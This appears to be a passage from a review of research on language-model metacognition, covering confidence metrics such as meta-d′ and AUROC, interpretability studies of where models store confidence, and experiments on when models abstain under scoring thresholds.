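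Meta-d′ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the ratings the model gave. Dividing it by the model's actual $d'$ gives the *M-ratio*. For example, if a model's $d'$ is 2 but its ratings are only as good as those of an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information behind the choice. A ratio above 1 is possible if the model gains information between the choice and the rating.

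Servajean and Servajean gave three models three tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it comes from speech or writing, and whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. The models answered and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in a single response. Each did this for 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the others. Five of the nine combinations show how the measures can disagree:

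| Model and task | $d'$ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

GPT-5's AUROC is much higher on sentiment than on the other tasks, but its M-ratio hardly changes. DeepSeek has a higher AUROC on sentiment than Mistral has on speech or writing, but a lower M-ratio. Difficulty may not fully explain these discrepancies, because the models used the full five-point scale only on the sentiment task, and the extra ties on the other tasks also lower AUROC.

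Across all nine combinations, the M-ratio ranged from 0.65 to 0.90 and was reliably below 1, so the ratings reflected much, but not all, of the information behind the models' choices. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent evidence that the M-ratio depends partly on task performance and on a general tendency to give high ratings.

### Open-ended questions

Meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, which a question like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't offer. Some researchers treat right and wrong answers as the two alternatives. Cacioli argues that $d'$ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the M-ratio ends up near 1 regardless of how well the model's confidence tracks correctness. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used this method, and Cacioli has withdrawn its M-ratio results.

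The current version uses a different score, the proportion of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}.$$

The denominator, the *entropy*, measures how uncertain we are, before seeing the confidence, about whether an answer is correct. The numerator, the *mutual information*, measures how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the example above, model A would score 0 and model B would score 1. The formula does not require a two-way choice or bell curves.

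Cacioli applied the new score to token probabilities from four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. On the trivia questions at a temperature of 1, scores ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2, the most accurate model, to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3, the least accurate. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85 and gave the same ranking, so the new score added little to the comparison. In all four models, confidence was least informative on questions about science and technology.

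Accuracy and monitoring can also change separately. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy, but for three of the four models confidence remained about as informative as before. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment on manipulating digits in which longer reasoning improved performance but made the models worse at assessing their own answers.

All these scores depend on marking the answers correctly. Cacioli's first automatic marker missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With those marks, the models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how much their confidence revealed about whether they were right. After Cacioli corrected the marking, the rank correlation was −0.80 on the trivia questions and zero on a second set, and Cacioli dropped the claim.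 Liu and colleagues' survey still cites the withdrawn M-ratio rankings as evidence that M-ratio and AUROC can rank models in opposite orders.

### The effect of the rating scale

Verbal ratings have a further problem, which is that models use very little of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The questions covered general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Results for four of the models were:

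| Model | Most frequent rating | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of answers) | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 90 (36%) | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible confidence ratings, and its three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of those it gave. When Gemini gave the maximum rating, it was right 79% of the time. This clustering makes expected calibration error (ECE) less reliable, because most bins contain few answers or none.

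Dai and Wang then changed the scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five made up 71% to 83% of ratings, though they are a fifth of the numbers on it. On a scale from 3 to 38, as many as 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the range. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' ratings clustered near the top and separated right from wrong answers less well.

A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for all six models and for a seventh that Dai and Wang added as a check. GPT-5.2's meta-d′, for instance, rose from 1.84 to 1.92 while accuracy stayed stable. This result needs some caution because Dai and Wang calculate $d'$ from how confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the method Cacioli rejects. Their M-ratios therefore don't measure how efficiently a model uses the information behind its answers. Their meta-d′ still reflects how well the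 ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, so the shorter scale may really be better, but comparing the scales by AUROC would be easier to interpret.

The clustering doesn't depend on any of these calculations. It suggests that verbal confidence comes partly from habits of writing numbers.

### Why accurate confidence is not enough

A high AUROC shows that confidence varies with correctness, but not that a separate meta level produced the confidence. The same forward passes that generate an answer also generate its token probabilities, with no further evaluation. In Cacioli's experiment, these probabilities alone achieved an AUROC of up to 0.85. Cacioli therefore counts as monitoring any internal signal that separates right from wrong answers, without requiring a second system. Steyvers and Peters set a stricter standard for people, whose confidence is usually thought to rest on a separate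 evaluation of the information that led to the answer. They suggest that language models may not make such an evaluation unless designed or prompted to.

Confidence can be accurate without reflecting anything about the particular answer. For example, a model might get 95% of geography questions and 45% of chemistry questions right, and always give a confidence of 0.95 for geography and 0.45 for chemistry. On a test with equal numbers of each, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is about 0.80, similar to the results for real models. Yet its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either subject, and the same confidence values could be read from a table of its average scores by subject.

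ECE, AUROC and meta-d′ also don't measure control, because they compare a rating with correctness and leave out what the model does next. When the rating comes after the answer, as it did in Servajean and Servajean's experiments, it can't change that answer.

In a separate experiment on decisions, Servajean and Servajean used prompts warning that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk. The models usually gave that answer less often. On the sentiment task, GPT-5's criterion moved from −0.63 when one answer was risky to 0.93 when the other was. In most comparisons $d'$ changed little, which suggests that the models switched borderline answers rather than random ones. But a model could do this using only the evidence behind its choice and a bias against the risky answer, without assessing how likely it was to be right. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models genuinely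 monitor themselves.

A model that monitors its answers well after giving them may still not adjust what it does before answering. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its wrong answers far more often than its right ones, but when it could ask for a hint or decline before answering, it answered directly 98.6% of the time.

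## Where a model computes its confidence

Confidence may track correctness because it comes from the same signal that selected the answer, or because it comes from a further evaluation of that answer. Researchers who study human decisions call these *first-order* and *second-order* accounts of confidence. The accounts differ on whether a system can detect an error after committing to an answer.

### First-order and second-order confidence

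*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares the accounts on a simple task, deciding whether an image is moving left or right. As in the theory behind meta-d′, a person's answer depends on a noisy piece of evidence. In this task, the evidence averages 1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, and the person answers "right" if it is above zero.

In the first-order model, the evidence that determines her choice also determines her confidence. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a value of 0.5 makes rightward motion 73% likely, so she answers "right" with a confidence of 0.73. Evidence that favoured "left" would have made her answer "left", so her confidence in her choice can fall as low as 0.5 but no lower, and she can't conclude that she chose wrongly.

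In the second-order model, a person's confidence depends on a sample of evidence that overlaps only partly with the sample behind their choice. If the two samples disagree strongly enough, confidence falls below 0.5 and the person detects the error. The calculation is the same as for judging someone else's answer. The person doesn't observe the evidence behind the choice and has to infer it, partly from the choice itself. In one simulation, confidence was about 0.7 even when the second sample favored neither option, because the choices were usually right. When the two samples are identical, the model reduces to the first-order one and error detection disappears.

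Error detection rules out the simplest first-order model, but it doesn't strictly require a separate evaluator. Fleming and Daw also describe a *postdecisional* model, which can detect errors because evidence keeps arriving after the choice. If the first look gives 0.5 and another gives −1.5, rightward motion is only 12% likely and the person changes her mind. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, conclude that people's confidence and error monitoring both rely on processing after the decision. The distinctive prediction of the second-order model is that making a choice improves confidence judgments. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments that support it.

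In a language model, the first-order signal would be the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) argues that a purely first-order model could not detect its errors. That claim is too strong for open-ended questions. If the best candidate has a probability of 0.3 and every other candidate is below 0.1, a first-order model can correctly report that its answer is probably wrong, but it can't prefer a different answer to the one it gave.

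### Computing confidence on request or in advance

Kumaran and colleagues tested two hypotheses about when a model computes the confidence it states. The *just-in-time* hypothesis is that the model computes nothing specific to confidence until someone asks for a rating, and then assesses the question and answer. The *cached retrieval* hypothesis is that the model assesses the answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it on request.

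The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, and trivia questions with answers a few tokens long. A prompt showed the model a question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break. The prompt then asked the model for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning, and ended with "Confidence:". Gemma had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

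The request for a rating can't have produced any confidence signal at the newline just after the answer, because the request comes after that newline and attention draws only on earlier tokens. But the prompt opens by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave before, which might itself lead the model to evaluate that answer.

Kumaran and colleagues compared the newline with the final colon, where the model produces its rating, and used the token immediately after the newline as a control.

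| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Final colon | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Shifts confidence, most at layers 21–25 | Shifts confidence, most at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | 24% recovery at layer 25 | Near-complete recovery after layer 30 | No recovery |
| Ablation | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swapping | Shifts confidence, most at layer 26 | Shifts confidence at later layers | No effect |

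The steering vector was the average of the activations for the 25 answers with the highest confidence ratings minus the average for the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting it had the opposite effect, even though the newline comes before the request for a rating.

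*Patching* tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a lost rating. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages, which prevented the model from assessing the answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. For example, the 24% recovery at the newline would raise a rating that had dropped from 0.85 to 0.05 to about 0.24. The strong recovery at the final colon is less informative because activations there directly produce the rating.

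*Ablation* tests whether the model's output depends on the information at a position. The researchers replaced the activations at the newline with an average over high- and low-confidence cases. This only partly disrupted the ratings, so other positions or layers probably carry some of the same information.

In the swap experiment, Kumaran and colleagues copied the newline activations from one question into another of similar length. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar confidence. The researchers conclude that the newline carries confidence and not just the content of the answer. But a signal that the question is obscure could also transfer between questions and lower the rating, even if the model hadn't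 evaluated the answer.

### Tracing the route to the rating

The remaining experiments blocked attention between chosen positions in a shorter prompt, which asked for a digit from 0 to 9 and had few tokens between the answer and the rating. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. Blocking its attention to the newline changed about 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect earlier, at layers 22–28. This order is consistent with information moving from the answer to the newline and then to the rating.

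The results for the longer prompt were less clear. Blocking the direct connection from the newline to the final colon had no effect, perhaps because information travelled through the more than one hundred tokens between them. When no later token could attend to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When only the newline could attend to it, 40% changed. The newline therefore carries much of the information, but later tokens may also assess the answer directly, including tokens in the request itself. Kumaran and colleagues rule out just-in-time computation at the final colon, but not at every position after the request.

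### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest value, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. A first-order account would predict that stated confidence closely follows token probabilities. Newline activations explained a further 38% of the variance. The 38% figure comes from layer 40, well above the layers where interventions at the newline had their largest effects, so it doesn't measure what the model retrieves from layer 25.

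Despite the extra information, stated confidence was slightly worse than the average token probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The model's evaluation may include biases as well as knowledge that token probabilities miss, and the model may lose information when it puts that evaluation into words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated ratings to a small group of components in the middle and late layers. Within each model, at least 80% of these components were the same across datasets.

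Kumaran and colleagues also intervened at the last token before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation there had no detectable effect on the rating, which is further evidence against a simple first-order account. But the position of the signal may depend on the task. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used questions with answer options and found that activations just before the answer explained up to 39% of the variance in verbal confidence, while activations before the options appeared explained almost none. When the options are already in the prompt, a model can evaluate them before choosing. The pre-answer activations predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59, so a signal can reflect the model's confidence without being a good predictor of whether its answer is right.

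The newline results held for two other sets of questions, for numerical ratings and for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping at the newline still affected its ratings, but ablation did not. Probes detected confidence information throughout the reasoning, most strongly near the end, so the model could probably retrieve it from there instead of from the newline. The main experiments suppressed reasoning and used very short answers, so they may reveal a simpler mechanism than the one a model uses in a long response. Kumaran and colleagues think cached retrieval is the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied, but that other mechanisms may overlap with it. They didn't test small changes in prompt wording or identify the attention components that retrieve the signal.

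### From confidence to error detection

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same signal helps a model detect its mistakes. They showed Gemma its earlier answers, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

Token probabilities did not predict which of the wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence predicted this better (0.74), and a probe at the newline, which again came before the request to check the answer, reached 0.96. The result suggests that a model's later verdict depends on an evaluation that its token probabilities don't contain.

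After rejecting a wrong answer, Gemma gave a different one 97% of the time, but the new answer was right only about a third of the time. The newline probe predicted which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.61), while a combination of stated confidence and other output measures did no better than chance. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Because the program always picked the most probable token, Kumaran and colleagues attribute the improvement to a second evaluation rather than chance. But the second prompt also contained the first answer and the verdict on it, and new text can change which answer is most probable.

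Patching gives stronger evidence that the newline matters. Corrupting the answer almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the newline at layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. But ablating the newline alone had no effect. At some layers, ablating both the newline and the last token of the answer did more damage than ablating the last token alone, which suggests that both positions hold the evaluation.

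### Known entities, entropy neurons and correctness probes

Before they answer, models also carry signals about what they know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals in Gemma 2 with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few active features from a large set. They counted a film, player, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active for names such as "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan" and the invented *20 Angry Men*. The features that best separated known from unknown names across all four categories were in the middle layers.

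Recognising a name doesn't guarantee knowing the requested fact. Someone may recognise a film without knowing who directed it. Features that respond to familiar names are more like the familiarity cues behind a person's feeling of knowing than like an evaluation of a completed answer. Familiarity can still influence whether a model answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and Anthropic summarises one of their findings as a default tendency to decline to answer.

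A familiarity signal can also have little visible effect. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a probe separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of about 0.99, even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the models still wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B consistently declined for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and only 7 of the 42 famous ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of those seven were among the famous athletes whose names produced weaker familiarity signals.

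*Entropy neurons* affect confidence just before the model chooses a token. *Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) shows that these neurons write to directions that have almost no direct effect on the token scores. They change the scores indirectly, because an operation called LayerNorm rescales the whole vector before the model converts it into scores, so a large addition in one of these directions shrinks everything else. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the leading token has a probability of 0.88. Halving the scores reduces this to 0.73 but leaves the same token in front.

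In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), removing three entropy neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the model's prediction error by only 0.1%. Removing them from a version without LayerNorm had no measurable effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, so these neurons can't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. They adjust the confidence of token probabilities, but this doesn't show that they evaluate the answer.

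Correctness probes can pick up any pattern in the activations that helps predict whether an answer is correct. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes on a model that forecasts events reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model had begun to reason, and worked best in layers 19–24. A probe used this early may mostly detect which questions are hard. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trains separate probes on activations from before and after the solution. Comparing them can test whether the model evaluates its answer, because a probe that detects only the difficulty of the question should be no more accurate after the solution than before it.

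### Decodable signals and used signals

Kumaran and colleagues used probes to decode information about both correctness and confidence from the token after the newline, but steering or patching that token had no effect. They would have overestimated its role if they had only used probes. Steering can also give misleading results, because a large enough change may affect behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

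*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this possibility on Ferrando and colleagues' entity features. The unknown-entity feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.75. When the feature was steered at the published strength, the model declined 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. But setting the feature near the top of its natural range at a single token raised that share by only 1.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no effect. Part of the gap arose because the published steering changed more tokens. An extreme value at the same single token raised the share by 12 points.

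Che and Li then copied the unknown-entity feature's natural value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one. This reproduced 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined, and the reverse swap removed 7%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. In another model, swapping a set of features for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects reproduced and removed about 95% of the normal difference, so the method can detect features that a model relies on.

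The two tests can also give different results. Che and Li constructed a broader known–unknown direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Copying its value reproduced 89% of the normal difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%. The value was nearly enough to produce the behaviour, yet the model barely depended on it at that position, perhaps because other components carried the same information. In Gemma, copying the value of a similar direction reproduced 27% of the difference, and removing it eliminated 61%.

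By this standard, Kumaran and colleagues' swaps are better evidence than their steering. At the larger of the two steering strengths, the altered newline activations were less similar to the originals than activations from different questions normally are to one another, although Kumaran and colleagues describe all their interventions as staying within natural variation. The swaps used activations that the model had produced itself. But each swap copied the newline's entire activation vector, which has 5,376 numbers in Gemma 3 27B, and any of them might have changed the rating. Che and Li's experiment on Gemma 2 shows how much this can matter. They asked the model about things under their common names and under rare aliases, and the common names raised accuracy by 11 points. Copying the full activation vector from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of that gain, while copying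 only the known-entity feature recovered none.

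## Abstaining as an act of control

Withholding an answer is one of the easiest forms of control to measure in a language model. A researcher can offer "I don't know" as a reply and count how often the model chooses it. As in Koriat and Goldsmith's free-report tests, the choice should depend on the model's confidence and the penalty for an error.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and abstaining earns nothing. Under Koriat and Goldsmith's rule, the model should then answer only when its probability $p$ of being correct satisfies

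$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 3$, the threshold is 0.75. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

When wrong answers carry no penalty, $k$ is 0 and so is the threshold, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models work this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

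A model with good monitoring can still have an incentive to guess. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and identify exactly which 60. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the first scores 60 and the second 70. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, the first still scores 60, but the second scores 70 − 90 = −20. A model that guesses may therefore be able to tell which of its answers are doubtful. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model's beliefs. The proof concerns incentives, so how much it explains about real models depends on how hard their developers optimise for such tests.

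Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold $t$ in each question, along with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) A single model could then, in principle, do best at every threshold by comparing its confidence with the number in the prompt. The proposal is also useful for research on metacognition, because an experimenter can change the rule for answering without changing the question or, presumably, the model's knowledge.

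### Confidence and abstention in four models

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 study by Dharshan Kumaran and others at Google DeepMind and Princeton, tests whether models abstain according to such a rule. The researchers gave each of 1,000 factual questions four answer options. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were three people and "Golden Gate".

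In Phase 1 each model had to choose one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, calibrated on a separate set of questions, and used a separate prompt to ask for a verbal rating of the answer. In Phase 2 they asked the same questions but added a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence from Phase 1 can't reflect the decision to abstain, because the model didn't yet have that option.

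| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Questions withheld | Accuracy when free to withhold | Accuracy with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 76% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 100% |

The last column shows what each model would have scored if it had answered the same number of questions but withheld its wrong answers first. (The fourth column follows from the published shares of right and wrong answers. For Gemma and Qwen the paper prints 60.5% and 73.1%, which don't match those shares.)

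To find out what determined abstention, the researchers fitted a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C \cdot \text{confidence} + \beta_D \cdot \text{difficulty}),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and difficulty is how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. Setting the probability to one half gives the confidence at which a model is as likely to abstain as to answer. For GPT-4o this implicit threshold was about 77%, and for Gemma it was about 38%. The estimate for GPT-4o is sensitive to the choice of regression, since the coefficients printed for confidence alone imply a threshold of about 56%. The transition was also gradual. An extra 10 points of confidence made GPT-4o about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain.

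For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any alternative predictor. The alternatives were difficulty, the similarity between the question and text retrieved from Wikipedia, and ten numbers summarising the question's wording and topic. The comparison was weak because the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions and the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the summaries they came from. Confidence also left most of GPT-4o's decisions unexplained, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.11, where 0 means no improvement over the average abstention rate.

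GPT-4o answered 43.4% of the questions and got 69.1% of those right. When forced to answer every question, it got 63.7% right, so with perfect selection it could have answered 43.4% without any errors. Withholding answers at random would have left its accuracy near 63.7%, which means its abstentions achieved about 15% of the possible improvement. Poor monitoring can't explain all of this shortfall. The AUROC of GPT-4o's calibrated confidence is 0.90 in the main text and 0.75 in the supplement. Even at 0.75, withholding the least confident 56.6% of answers would raise accuracy to roughly 82%, assuming confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. GPT-4o's output probabilities therefore seem to contain information about its errors that its abstentions did not reflect.

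The prompt may partly explain this. It said that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question did have a correct option. A model could therefore abstain because it treated the options as unreliable, even if its confidence in its own knowledge was not particularly low.

Verbal confidence also predicted abstention in all four models after the researchers controlled for calibrated confidence and the other predictors. This is surprising because the verbal ratings poorly separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60. Similarly, the confidence of Koriat and Goldsmith's students was a better predictor of whether they gave an answer than of whether the answer was right. The researchers see the result in the models as consistent with a second-order evaluation that contributes to the decision to abstain.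 But the result is a correlation, and a general reluctance to commit to an answer on some kinds of question could lower the rating and raise abstention without any evaluation of the answer.

Some evidence suggests that something besides confidence also influences whether Gemma abstains. Its activations just before its forced answer in Phase 1 predicted which questions it would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers removed everything that the two confidence measures could predict. A correctness signal from the same activations added nothing (0.51). The activations thus carry information about what Gemma will decline even when it cannot decline, and the researchers leave open what that information is.

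### Steering the decision

In Phase 3, the researchers tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in Phase 2 and computed a margin for each, the probability of the best option minus the probability of abstaining. They then made a steering vector by taking the average activation for 25 questions with high margins and subtracting the average for 25 with low margins. They added this vector, or its reverse, to one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

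Averaged over layers 30–40, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and on 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering, compared with about 28% without steering. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

It is less clear what the vector represents, because the two sets of questions differed in both Gemma's confidence and its probability of abstaining. Its confidence in its best option averaged 0.64 in the first set and 0.29 in the second, while its probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the first and 0.27 in the second. The vector may therefore encode the choice between answering and abstaining, in which case adding it only pushes the model toward one or the other.

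The researchers address this with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in policy, meaning how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. Controlling for question difficulty barely changed the 67.1% figure.

But they measured the shift in confidence as the change in the best option's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every other option. The supposed intermediate variable is therefore the change in the quantity that determines whether Gemma abstains. It would account for much of the effect whether the vector altered Gemma's assessment of its knowledge or only its preference for the fifth option.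 Building the vector from activations in Phase 1, when Gemma could not yet abstain, would be a better test. The researchers used Phase 2 activations because they wanted the vector to come from the same setting in which they applied it.

### Instructed thresholds

In Phase 4 the researchers changed the rule for answering and tried to keep the model's confidence the same. In the prompt, they told the model to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100 without writing the rating down, to answer if the rating was above a threshold, and otherwise to choose the fifth option. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

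All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and at a given threshold they abstained more on questions where their Phase 1 confidence was low. This is the study's best evidence of control, because the researchers set the threshold and measured confidence beforehand. In GPT-4o, the threshold and confidence influenced abstention about equally.

The models did not apply the threshold accurately, however. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was

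$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6,$$

with both quantities in percent. A model that followed the instruction would have a $T_{50}$ equal to its confidence. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, its $T_{50}$ was about 46, so it often withheld answers that it should have given. DeepSeek came closest to the ideal, with a $T_{50}$ of about 76 at the same confidence, but its transition was very gradual. Its fitted curve implies that at 80% confidence it would abstain 13% of the time with a threshold of 0 and only 65% of the time with a threshold of 100.

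*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. A model that accepts that one of four options is correct should give its best option at least a 25% chance, so under the instruction it should never have abstained. Raising the threshold did make GPT-4o's answers more accurate, but only by about one percentage point for every 10-point increase.

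The choice of models and prompts also favoured the hypothesis. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in Phase 2. With the original Phase 4 prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so the effect didn't depend on a single phrasing, and choosing a prompt this way doesn't guarantee that abstention will follow confidence. The results still show that some models can use confidence to abstain under a suitable prompt, but they provide little evidence of how often models do so by default.

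### Offering abstention and setting a threshold

Moon separated the effect of a threshold from the effect of telling a model that it may abstain. The main experiment used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and questions with short written answers. The prompts used a rescaled version of the scoring rule by Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing and abstaining earns $t$. Adding $k$ to each score in the original rule and dividing by $1+k$ gives this version. Half the prompts also included an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain".

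| Average abstention rate | No scoring rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a large effect on how often the models abstained, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, abstention even fell as the threshold rose. Across five thresholds, one model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at one threshold and then answering at a stricter one, which no fixed level of confidence can justify. Researchers who tested only one threshold, with the extra line in the prompt, would have found a high abstention rate and might have mistaken it for caution based on the threshold.

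To test whether poor monitoring was the cause, Moon then showed the models their own answers, stated the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, a model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale where 0 means the threshold has no effect and 1 means full compliance, the models averaged 0.04. For the OLMo 3 models, which gave the stated probability a lot of weight, this looks like a failure of control. Two of the other model families gave their own assessment about as much weight as the stated probability, so for them the test doesn't fully rule out a monitoring problem.

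It is also easier for a model to apply a threshold to a given number than to its own confidence. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the same test. But with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

These results are compatible with Phase 4 of the Google DeepMind study, which used much larger models, multiple-choice questions and a prompt that told the model to assess its confidence first. Other evaluations that Moon reviews had results between the two. In a later study by Kalai's group, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than they would have by abstaining every time. RiskEval found that abstention barely changed with the stated penalty, and that applying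 a threshold to the models' verbal confidence afterwards gave better results. I-CALM found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

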